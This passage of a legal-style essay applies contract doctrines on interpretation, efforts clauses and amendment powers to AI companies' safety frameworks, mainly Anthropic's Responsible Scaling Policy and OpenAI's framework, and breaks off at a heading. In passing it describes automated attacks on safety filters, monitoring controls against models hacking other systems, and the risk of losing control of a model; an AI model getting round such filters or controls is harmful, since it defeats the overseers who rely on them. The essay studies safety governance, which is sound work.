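A policy needs someone inside the company who can settle its meaning, because staff will have questions that can't wait for a formal amendment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left judgement calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. By analogy with *Firestone*, a reader would accept any reasonable interpretation from that officer, even if another seemed better.

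OpenAI's framework gives its Safety Advisory Group a narrower power, the final say on whether the framework covers a particular model when that is unclear. Nobody doubted that the framework covered GPT-5.3-Codex, so that power did not apply. The chief executive or a delegate makes "all final decisions", but the power to approve a release does not obviously include the power to decide what the framework means. An outsider therefore has little reason to defer to OpenAI's reading of the disputed sentence.

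When an officer has the power to interpret, *Glenn* suggests asking whether the officer's pay or position depends on people who want the release, and whether past interpretations have nearly always relaxed the company's duties. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms and depend on the leadership for reappointment, so the group is hardly separate from the people who approve releases.

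Anthropic also relaxed its duties when it decided whether steady progress could count as a "dramatic acceleration". But it added its answer to the policy in July, with an explanation, before relying on the new wording in its August report. Readers could dispute the interpretation, but they did not have to discover it in a note about a model already on sale.

### Settling the meaning before it matters

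Companies could adopt a rule of publishing every interpretation before using it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to delay GPT-5.3-Codex, or apply the stricter reading to that model and save the narrower one for the next. But ambiguities often come to light in the middle of a release, when a company has the least time to publish anything and the strongest reason to choose the easier reading.

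A default to the stricter reading handles unexpected cases better. It would have required OpenAI to prepare a safeguards report in February. The company could still have argued in the report that the model lacked autonomy, but it would have needed evidence. A default also gives the company a reason to fix unclear sentences early. Its main drawback is that a company may write fewer specific duties in response, since a promise of "appropriate" mitigations is much harder to read strictly.

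A company could also let someone outside it decide what its wording means. Gallagher, who writes from the Midas Project's side, notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a release. Resolving them would take much less work than reviewing a model. METR needed eleven weeks and confidential data to review Anthropic's risk report, whereas a lawyer with OpenAI's public framework could have said within days what the disputed sentence required. Whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy would have remained a separate, harder question.

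The default is the most useful of these for a company that will adopt only one, because it works even when nobody has foreseen the problem. A clause could combine it with advance publication:

> If a sentence in this framework has more than one reasonable meaning, we will follow the one that protects most against severe harm until we publish a clarification. A clarification that reduces our duties applies only to models whose testing begins after we publish it. It must quote the sentence and give our reasons.

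OpenAI admitted that its wording was ambiguous, so this clause would have bound it to the stricter reading. A company that had agreed to the clause would be slower to admit ambiguity, and could insist that its preferred reading was the only reasonable one. So someone other than the company should decide whether a sentence is ambiguous, even if the company keeps the power to rewrite that sentence for future models.

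## Promises to try: best efforts, reasonable efforts and public goals

A promise can have one clear meaning and still be hard to enforce, because it is only a promise to try. Lawyers call this an efforts clause. A seller who promises to deliver by Friday breaks the promise by delivering on Saturday, but one who promises "reasonable efforts" to deliver by Friday breaks it only by neglecting some sensible step. Late delivery alone doesn't prove a breach, so the buyer has to find out what the seller did and what else the seller could have done.

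Efforts clauses suit work whose result depends partly on luck or on other people, which is true of much safety work. No company can honestly promise that nobody will ever get around its safeguards, but it can promise to look hard for the weaknesses first. When Cardozo read a promise of effort into Otis Wood's contract with Lady Duff-Gordon, he did not have to decide how much effort such a promise requires, but later courts did.

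### How far a company must go against its own interest

In 1972 the Falstaff Brewing Corporation bought the Ballantine beer brands for $4 million plus 50 cents for every barrel it sold over the next six years. It also promised to use its "best efforts to promote and maintain a high volume of sales". Falstaff lost money on Ballantine, and in 1975 a new controlling shareholder, Paul Kalmanovitz, cut Ballantine's advertising budget from about $1 million a year to $115,000 and closed distribution centres. Falstaff returned to profit while Ballantine's sales collapsed.

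In *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that Falstaff had broken its promise. Judge Henry Friendly wrote that Falstaff did not have to "spend itself into bankruptcy", but it could not pursue profit without fairly considering the effect on Ballantine's volume. The seller's trustee only had to show that Falstaff did not care about Ballantine's sales, not identify the steps that would have kept them up. The burden of proof then shifted to Falstaff, which failed to show that it could have done nothing significant without financial disaster.

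An English case went further in requiring a company to bear a loss. In 2005 Blackpool Airport signed a fifteen-year agreement to use its "best endeavours" to promote the services of Jet2.com, a low-cost airline. Jet2 scheduled flights early in the morning and late at night, and the airport stayed open for them for four years. In October 2010 the airport, which was losing money, began refusing flights outside its normal hours with little warning to Jet2.

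The Court of Appeal ruled for Jet2 by two to one in *Jet2.com v Blackpool Airport* (2012). Lord Justice Moore-Bick reasoned that a low-cost airline needs to fly outside the airport's normal opening hours to operate its aircraft profitably, and that anyone who promises best endeavours should expect some cost, though how much depends on the contract. He left open whether the airport could have stopped if Jet2 had no prospect of ever running the services profitably. Lord Justice Lewison dissented because the agreement did not mention opening hours or how much money the airport was required to lose.

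Lord Justice Longmore, in the majority, gave a test that works well for safety frameworks. Courts should usually enforce a promise of best endeavours unless its object is too vague or the parties have supplied no criteria for judging the effort. The promise to use best endeavours to promote Jet2's services passed this test, but a promise to use best endeavours to make AI go well would fail on both grounds.

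In *Williams v. Energy Transfer* (2017), Energy Transfer had agreed to buy Williams, another pipeline company, in a deal worth more than $30 billion. Energy prices then fell, the deal became a burden, and Energy Transfer no longer wanted it. The deal could not close without an opinion from Energy Transfer's tax lawyers, who concluded that they could not give one. The trial judge found no breach because Energy Transfer had done nothing to block the opinion.

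The Delaware Supreme Court held that the trial judge had required too little of Energy Transfer. The company had a duty to take all reasonable steps to get the opinion, so standing by could be a breach. If Williams proved a breach, Energy Transfer would have to show that its inaction had not materially contributed to the failure to get the opinion. Williams still lost, because the majority saw no sign that more effort would have changed the lawyers' minds. Chief Justice Strine dissented.

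An AI company can be in Energy Transfer's position when a safety test threatens a launch. Under *Williams*, a company that had promised reasonable efforts to complete the test would have to answer the testers' questions and give them access to the model, not just leave them alone.

### Why "best" and "reasonable" often mean the same

Many lawyers who draft takeover agreements rank these phrases, with "best efforts" at the top, "reasonable best efforts" below it and "commercially reasonable efforts" near the bottom. Judges have mostly not adopted this ranking. The contract in *Williams* used "commercially reasonable efforts" for the tax opinion and "reasonable best efforts" for completing the deal, and the court read both as a duty to take all reasonable steps. The judge in *Akorn* did much the same a year later.

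The phrases converge because "best efforts" can't mean everything possible, which would have required Falstaff to ruin itself, and "reasonable efforts" must mean more than whatever is convenient, or the promise would be illusory. English judges distinguish more between the phrases. In *Rhodia v Huntsman* (2007), the High Court suggested that "reasonable endeavours" probably requires taking one reasonable course of action, and "best endeavours" all of them. But the two sides in *Jet2* agreed that "best endeavours" and "all reasonable endeavours" meant the same thing.

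A company that changes "reasonable efforts" to "best efforts" in its safety framework therefore promises little more, at least to an American reader. It would promise much more by naming the conduct that readers should measure its effort against.

### Yardsticks in three drug and device cases

When a large company buys a small one with an unfinished product, it often pays part of the price later, if the product reaches agreed milestones. The sellers worry that the buyer will lose interest, so they ask for an efforts clause. Three Delaware decisions from 2024 depended on clauses that all used the phrase "commercially reasonable efforts" but defined it differently.

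In 2019, Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion and promised to pay up to $2.35 billion more if milestones were met. J&J had to make the efforts it usually made for its own "priority medical device products" of similar potential and at a similar stage. J&J already had a competing robot, called Verb. It tested Auris's iPlatform robot against Verb and then made the Auris team combine the two, which set iPlatform back.

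In *Fortis Advisors v. Johnson & Johnson*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will found that J&J did not treat its priority devices this way, and that it had deceived Auris about a milestone for another product. She awarded more than $1 billion. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the decision, including the finding on efforts. It reversed her on one milestone because the contract named one type of regulatory approval and she had used the implied duty of good faith to substitute another. The court sent the damages back to her to recalculate.

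The other two contracts defined the required efforts by comparison with other companies. In *Himawan v. Cephalon*, the buyer had to make the efforts that a company with "substantially the same resources and expertise" would make. The sellers sought up to $200 million after the buyer stopped developing their drug as a treatment for an inflammatory disease of the gullet. In a clinical trial, the drug had reduced the relevant white blood cells but had not relieved symptoms better than a placebo. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock concluded that a similar company could sensibly have stopped too. The sellers got nothing, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision.

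Alexion bought Syntimmune in 2018 for $400 million, plus up to $800 million in milestone payments. It promised to make the efforts typical of drug companies "similar in size and scope" working on similar products. AstraZeneca then bought Alexion and ended the programme in 2021. In *Shareholder Representative Services v. Alexion*, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found a breach because the merger had brought targets for cost savings and product launches, and a typical company without them would have continued. She held that Alexion owed $130 million for a milestone it had already reached. In 2025 she added about $181 million for the later milestones, multiplying each payment by the probability that the drug would have reached that milestone.

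Cephalon and Alexion both abandoned a drug, but for different reasons. Cephalon had weak trial results, which would have discouraged any company, while Alexion had merger targets that were specific to it. An outward-facing standard, which compares a company with its peers, prevents it from using private reasons to justify making too little effort, but gives no protection if the whole industry makes too little effort. In AI, only a handful of companies are comparable, and outsiders know little about what each spends on safety.

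An inward-facing standard, which compares a company's efforts with how it treats its own products, avoids that problem. A company that assigns its best engineers to its flagship product can promise to treat its safeguards the same way. But checking that promise requires internal information. Fortis obtained J&J's through litigation, while readers of a safety framework would need the company to publish it.

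### Effort words in safety texts

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises in some circumstances to "make a significant effort to meet or exceed" a rival's safety measure. The promise has a fairly definite object, the rival's measure, so it passes the first half of Longmore's test. But a reader can't tell whether ten people working for a month would count as a significant effort. "Aim to minimize", another common phrase, is even looser, because a company can always reduce a risk a little further but can also claim at any point that it has done enough.

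Anthropic uses a better form of commitment for its existing defences against biological and chemical weapons. It will keep its filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the screening software it introduced in 2025. This standard is the company's own work at a fixed past date, so it can't weaken as the company's habits change. Anthropic doesn't guarantee how well the filters will work against future attackers, but a reviewer could run the old and new filters against the same attacks and compare the results.

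The Paris Call, an international declaration of 9 November 2026, has much weaker wording. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Developers commit to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which they qualify again with "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

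The declaration does not name anyone to judge what is appropriate, so each company will presumably judge for itself. The reference to existing practices is worse, because it can be read as measuring a company against whatever it already does. A company that has never admitted an evaluator could then comply without changing anything. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

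Other parts of the declaration are firmer. Developers commit to implement mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training, and this commitment is not qualified by "where appropriate". All the signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. If an authority adopted such a standard, a company would find it harder to argue that evaluation was inappropriate.

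The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September, contains few such qualifiers. Its looseness is in the verbs, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

- Companies are to "implement robust internal controls" to monitor their models and to ensure that the models do not hack other systems. An outsider can ask whether the controls exist, but "robust" has no measure.
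- They are to "empower an internal team" to check the controls. A memo could empower a team that has no budget, and nothing obliges the company to act on a request for one.
- They are to "partner with" an independent auditor or evaluator. Anyone can check this if the company names the auditor, though a partnership might produce one narrow assessment or fifty broad ones.

The fourth layer, an independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports, is about as easy to check as the third. Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive told reporters it was only "a start".

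### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

A company can also promise effort by publishing a goal with a date and reporting whether it met the goal. Anthropic has done so since February 2026 in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which its scaling policy requires. The policy describes the goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says the company will openly grade itself against them. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's commitments weren't commitments either, and that "we need new words for things".

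The goals are still easier to check than a promise of "significant effort". Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording and dates of goals that the company has finished, changed or dropped.

| Goal set in February 2026 | First target | What Anthropic recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April; it then set further deadlines and moved one |
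| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Done on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Done as of 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet |
| Match outside hackers at finding ways around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October 2026 |

The last of these is the clearest success. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways around its filters. Anthropic aimed to develop an internal method that matched or exceeded the participants' collective abilities, and said in advance that it would write a report comparing the two sets of findings. It then built an automated system and ran it on eight bounty questions against three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the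 other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

Those results are strong and came almost three months early, but the goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic reports results only for its biological filters. The best single submission also doesn't quite measure everyone's collective ability, because a hundred people may find many different weaknesses and a defender has to fix them all. Anthropic graded the work itself and has promised a fuller account.

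The goal on Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, went less well. Anthropic had promised to systematically check a sample of its training data and to try thoroughly to break its own arguments that the models are safe. It ran the data check, learned nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. It also tested its safety arguments, but "not as extensively as we had intended". Stopping a check that added nothing was sensible, but the testing fell short of the promise. Anthropic admitted this in the text, yet 18 days after the deadline it marked the goal "retired".

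Anthropic had already loosened part of that goal in July, in a change it called a clarification. At first, it had 90 days after a relevant internal update to update the public Constitution. Now the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new version, which may be much later.

Anthropic also delayed one of the security projects. Ten days before a May deadline for listing what an extremely secure research environment would need, it moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on general security improvements. In October it said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", although it had set physical security aside. But it had also built working prototypes, when the deadline required only an inventory and an estimate of costs and timelines.

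In the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". This promise covers only one reason for weakening a goal. Anthropic explained the May delay as a change of priorities and the October retirement as allowing time to reconsider which goals work best, so by its own account neither falls under the promise. An outsider who suspected that the real reason was inability would need internal evidence, as in a dispute about the purpose of a decision.

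The Roadmap also makes a softer promise. Anthropic expected to have accomplished "most" of its listed goals by the time AI could dramatically accelerate research, perhaps in early 2027. It declared its acceleration threshold met on 10 November 2026. By then it had completed three of the six goals: the security projects, the policy proposals and the automated attacks on its filters. It had retired the alignment goal, and the other two, comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development and automated investigation of attacks, were not due until 1 January. Whether Anthropic had accomplished "most" of the goals depends on how the retired one is counted.

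### Making effort checkable

An inward-facing standard compares a company's effort on a commitment with its effort on its other work, so the company can lower the standard by neglecting all of its work. A resource floor, which is a minimum amount of money, staff time or computing power, prevents this. The company also has to keep records, or nobody can tell whether it met the standard or the floor.

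In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured, over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible ten months later. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, said that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power. But OpenAI had set no minimum for any single year and published no account of how much computing power it had provided, so no outsider could show that it had fallen behind.

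Suppose Northfold, the invented company from the earlier release dispute, wants to promise a serious search for weaknesses in its safeguards. It could write:

> Before each release, we will spend at least half as many staff hours attacking our safeguards as we spend improving the model's performance, and never fewer than 3,000. An automated method may replace staff hours if an outside reviewer confirms that it finds at least as much. We will log the hours, the attacks we tried and every request for more time or computing power that we refused. We will show the reviewer the log and publish the totals.

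Northfold spends 10,000 hours improving its next model, so this clause requires 5,000 hours of attacks. It logs 3,600. Anyone with the two totals can see that Northfold is 1,400 hours short, even though a spokesperson could defend 3,600 hours as "a significant effort". Northfold is in a hurry with the following model and spends only 4,000 hours on performance. Half of that is 2,000, which is below the 3,000-hour floor, so Northfold must spend 3,000 hours on attacks.

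The clause allows for automation because a minimum set in hours would soon go out of date. Anthropic's system did in two days what had taken people weeks, and a company shouldn't have to waste staff time to keep its promise. The log has to list the attacks as well as the time because Northfold could otherwise pad its hours by having junior staff repeat attacks it knows will fail.

The refused requests may be the most revealing entries. Ballantine's trustee won by showing that Falstaff did not care about sales, and a reviewer could look for similar evidence in the refusals. If Northfold's testers asked for another week to pursue a promising attack and a manager refused because of the launch date, the reviewer would know of a specific step the company chose not to take. A refusal might still be reasonable, for example if the testers had already found the same weakness another way, but the manager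 would have to explain it.

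## Changing the policy or leaving it when competitors do not follow

Northfold could also avoid its 5,000 hours of attacks by deleting the clause a week before the release. Safety frameworks generally let companies amend them, and companies need to because tests and threats change. But if a company can rewrite a promise at any moment, the promise looks much like Strong's offer to wait until he wanted his money. American judges have often faced this problem in disputes over arbitration clauses, which send complaints from a company's staff or customers to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

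### When a power to amend makes a promise illusory

In November 1997 the oil-services company Halliburton told its employees that from January their disputes with the company would go to arbitration. Anyone who stayed in the job accepted the new rules. James Myers stayed and later sued over a demotion he blamed on discrimination. He argued that Halliburton could change or end the arbitration programme whenever it liked, so it had promised nothing and he did not have to arbitrate.

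The Texas Supreme Court ruled against him in *In re Halliburton* (2002). Halliburton could not apply an amendment to a dispute it already knew about. It had to give ten days' notice before ending the programme, and disputes that arose before the programme ended stayed under the old rules.

Blockbuster, the video rental chain, had left itself much freer to change its terms. Cathryn Harris sued because the company had passed customers' film choices to Facebook, where their friends could see them. Blockbuster pointed to the arbitration clause in its website terms, which it could modify "at any time", with or without notice. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal judge in Texas held that the clause was illusory because Blockbuster could change it even for disputes that had already begun, although it had not tried to do so.

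*Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2012) shows that requiring notice of changes isn't enough to make a promise binding. John Carey, who sold memberships for the gym chain, sued for unpaid overtime. The company's employee handbook contained an arbitration clause. The company could revise the handbook, but had to notify staff in writing, with approval from its chief executive or a delegate. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit still found the clause illusory, because the company could announce a change and apply it to a claim that an employee already had.

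A company that wants to keep its power to amend should therefore give notice of changes and leave existing disputes under the old rules. The Fifth Circuit later added that the power must apply equally to both sides' claims, a requirement that doesn't carry over to a policy with only one side. Other courts are more lenient. In 1998 a California court enforced 24 Hour Fitness's arbitration clause because it read the company's power to amend as limited by the duty of good faith. But an AI company should write down the limits itself, since a court may not supply them.

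In a safety framework, a model that may already have triggered a duty is the closest equivalent to an existing dispute. A company that changes its policy for later models is learning from experience. Changing the policy for a model it is already testing is like changing the rules for an existing dispute, which Halliburton had promised not to do.

### What Anthropic changed, and what it disclosed

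Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it does not have to give the public advance notice.

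The policy also requires Anthropic to record the differences in a changelog. The table draws on the changelog in version 3.4 and omits revisions to the threshold for automated research.

| Version | A change it made | What the changelog disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Stopped requiring basic security to cover attempts to copy a model by training another on its answers | The change and the reason |
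| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define each safety level one step ahead | The change and the reason |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Removed more kinds of insider from the stricter security standard | The old scope, the new scope and the reason |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Ended the promise to pause | "a comprehensive rewrite", with a link to the announcement |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | The change |
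| 3.4, July 2026 | Gave full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, where all staff with regular clearance had received them | The change and the reason |

The promise Anthropic dropped in version 2.1 was about AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered tiers of protection that rise with a model's dangerous abilities. In 2023 it had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", which would have kept it from designing a standard when it already had a model that needed one. In March 2025 it decided that different dangers do not fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

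Anthropic had a sensible reason for the change, but the new promise gave less warning. Under version 2.2, the company had to describe the safeguards for each threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached it, and could do so as late as the day before. It planned to explain ASL-4 "in a future update", but the next update, version 3.0, dropped the higher levels. GovAI notes that Anthropic had never clearly defined them.

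Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the dropped promise on 22 May 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first ASL-3 model. "Quietly" is a little unfair, because the change had been in the policy's changelog for 52 days. But Anthropic did not flag it on its web page of past versions, and readers there had to open a marked-up PDF to find it. When Obsolete asked about the promise, Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to the October 2024 revision, although the changelog lists the decision under March 2025.

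The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could update the policy at any time, saying it had "a defined process in place". 24 Hour Fitness also had a process, which involved its chief executive's approval. A process makes it harder for one executive to rewrite a policy on a whim, but it protects outsiders only if it includes someone who can refuse a change and has no stake in the release. The Trust comes closest to filling that role, but Anthropic only has to consult it.

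The narrowing of the security standard looks worse. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a capable foreign intelligence service. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting for anyone else.

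Anthropic argued that the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by tricking the filters than by having an employee steal it. This argument is plausible, but it didn't depend on the timing, and Anthropic made the change in the week before it first had to meet the standard. No public evidence shows whether it could have met the old wording on 22 May. In its favour, Anthropic described the change accurately and applied ASL-3 to the model as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed it.

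### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's largest change has the least informative entry in the changelog. Someone who read only the changelog would learn in some detail why the company stopped worrying about certain copying attacks in 2024, but not that it had withdrawn its promise to pause. The public learned of the withdrawal the same day from other sources. In a passage GovAI quotes, Karnofsky called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the biggest change in the new version.

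Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives much the same reason as Karnofsky, which is a collective action problem. If one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Under the Halliburton test, this counts in the company's favour, because it changed the rule before it had to apply it. However, the threshold for automated research was not far off, since two weeks earlier Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

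People disagree about how firm the old promise was. Anthropic had always kept an exception that depended on what competitors did, although the policy's opening pages made the promise sound unconditional. GovAI traces the history of this exception in a footnote. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The policy's second version broadened it to cover any developer that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case Anthropic could lower its own protections, and it said it would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

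A reader commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's explanation of the rewrite, quoted an earlier piece about such policies: "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development". The reader thought it would be odd if that had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying", though the earlier piece also warned that responsible companies might be bound while reckless ones rushed ahead. Anthropic's policy contained the exception, so the company had not promised an unconditional pause. But a promise on the first page with its exception in a footnote will mislead most readers, and GovAI says the company gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

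GovAI's researchers at first disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, but later viewed it more favorably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and invoke the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies without adding anything in return.

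Their case against the second option is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic can still argue under the new policy that its models add little risk. Invoking the old exception would also have been visible, because Anthropic would have had to identify a rival that had passed a threshold without equivalent protections, and people could have disputed that claim.

Mowshowitz points out that if Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations are what it would take to keep people safe, then anything less, including what Anthropic promises to do alone, is not enough. Anthropic could accept this but reply that no single company can keep people safe. That reply supports the decision not to pause alone, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't promise more of the less demanding steps. For example, GovAI suggests minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals and board approval before the company deploys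 models above a certain level.

Before the rewrite, Anthropic had to maintain strong protections unless a competitor's conduct released it from them. In practice, the new policy requires Anthropic to maintain more modest protections by default, and stronger ones only if competitors' conduct or a lack of competitors makes them necessary.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic set out three such duties in an appendix. It has a separate rule for decisions based on marginal risk, the risk its models add beyond what other companies' models already pose. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has an exception closer to Anthropic's old one.

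| Clause | Evidence required | Who judges it | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays if it is ahead | "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic matches careful rivals, and delays until it does | "strong evidence" that all relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk | Anthropic | No duty to match or delay |
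| Anthropic makes a significant effort to match a better safeguard | "strong evidence" that a rival's measure is much better and would cost Anthropic no more | Anthropic | No duty to try |
| Anthropic goes ahead because its marginal risk is low | A published comparison with competitors, if it finds that the industry's total risk is high | Anthropic's board and Trust, if the argument plays a "major role" | The policy does not settle it |
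| OpenAI lowers its safeguards | Rigorous confirmation that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Safeguards stay as they are |

The last column matters most, because companies know little about each other's unreleased models and security. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its three scenarios applies. In those cases it has no obligations under the appendix, so a rival's secrecy loosens Anthropic's duties. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards in place when it lacks that information.

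Anthropic's first clause also makes a delay easier to end than to start. The duty to delay starts only on clear evidence of a lead, but it ends when Anthropic no longer believes the lead is significant. A rumour about a competitor could end a delay that began after months of analysis. Requiring clear evidence to end the delay as well would fix this, or Anthropic could publish what changed its mind.

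The clauses also leave a gap. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals all have highly capable models, and two of the rivals have excellent protections while the third has almost none. The first duty does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead. The second does not apply because it covers only cases where all the competitors are careful. Only the third applies, and it requires a significant effort to match particular measures but no delay. One careless company therefore releases Anthropic from having to match the two careful ones. This follows from the collective-action argument, since a delay would not stop the careless company, but Anthropic also said it was preparing for this situation.

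### Marginal risk

Arguments from marginal risk have a flaw that appears when several companies make them at once. Suppose ten attacks a year succeed when attackers have no help from AI, and fifty succeed when they can use an unguarded model. The first company to release such a model adds forty attacks. A second company then releases a similar model and adds almost none, because the attackers already have what they need. The first company can now also say, correctly, that its model adds almost none, since withdrawing it would leave attackers with the second, yet the two models together still add forty attacks a year.

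Anthropic deals with part of this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If it finds that the industry's overall risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish how it compares with competitors, how that comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. In the example, readers would at least learn about the forty attacks.

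If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This gives the Trust a veto that it does not have over ordinary Risk Reports, which it only receives. GovAI describes the approval as necessary whenever a decision rests partly on marginal risk, but Anthropic requires it only when the argument's role is "major" and did not say who decides that. A simple test would be to delete the argument from the report and count its role as major if the remaining reasons no longer justify going ahead.

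OpenAI's exception has other conditions. OpenAI must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which is a marginal-risk argument with the same flaw. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. These last three conditions are better because outsiders would know that OpenAI had used the exception and could test its filters against the rival's. But "more protective" is easy to satisfy when the rival has no filters, and OpenAI set no deadline for restoring its safeguards.

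### One document for the law and another for everything else

In December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under the law. It said its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy would still describe what it believed best practice should be, even where that differed from the law. It also praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' existing practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic openly withdrew the promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Because the two documents were separate, it could revise its best-known safety promise without revising the framework it had filed under the law.

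OpenAI has had the same structure since it published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, three months after the Midas Project accused it of violating SB 53. The change may have moved OpenAI's more specific promises out of the law's reach, though the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI intended this. ConductAtlas' *Framework Update Commitment* quotes OpenAI's promise to update the new document as models and regulations develop, and notes that OpenAI does not say how it will notify anyone. ConductAtlas rates this as low severity because such clauses are standard. SB 53 has its own rule on publishing changes to these frameworks, so the omission matters less here than in a voluntary policy.

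A good argument for having two documents is that lawyers tend to remove anything ambitious from a text that could lead to a fine, so a company with only one document might promise less. But readers then have to work out which document contains a given promise and what happens if the company breaks it. Each company could settle this with a short table showing whether the law applies to each of its main commitments.

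In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer who had disputed OpenAI's reading of its framework, criticized the rewrite and the two-document structure. He was responding to a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his nine complaints about the company. The fifth was that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. The sixth was that it had been the first company to create a weaker compliance framework beside its main policy, and that this framework had no binding provisions on internal deployment, the use of models inside the company.

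In a long reply, Dario Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better. But according to Mowshowitz's summary, he defended both the rewrite and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. He also listed steps that were "pro-safety and commercially costly to us". Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that two of these were holding back Anthropic's Mythos model for four months and turning away companies under Chinese control.

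Those steps are evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety when nothing obliges it to, but Calvin's complaint was about what obliges it. Amodei himself wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The steps he lists concern Anthropic's willingness, while Calvin's complaint still applies because the rewrite removed a requirement.

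The need for flexibility explains why a company might not want to fix in advance when it will pause, but not why Anthropic left internal deployment out of its compliance framework entirely. Anthropic could have included a flexible rule, like the one already in its voluntary policy that brings riskier internal models into its Risk Reports.

### Limits on the power to change

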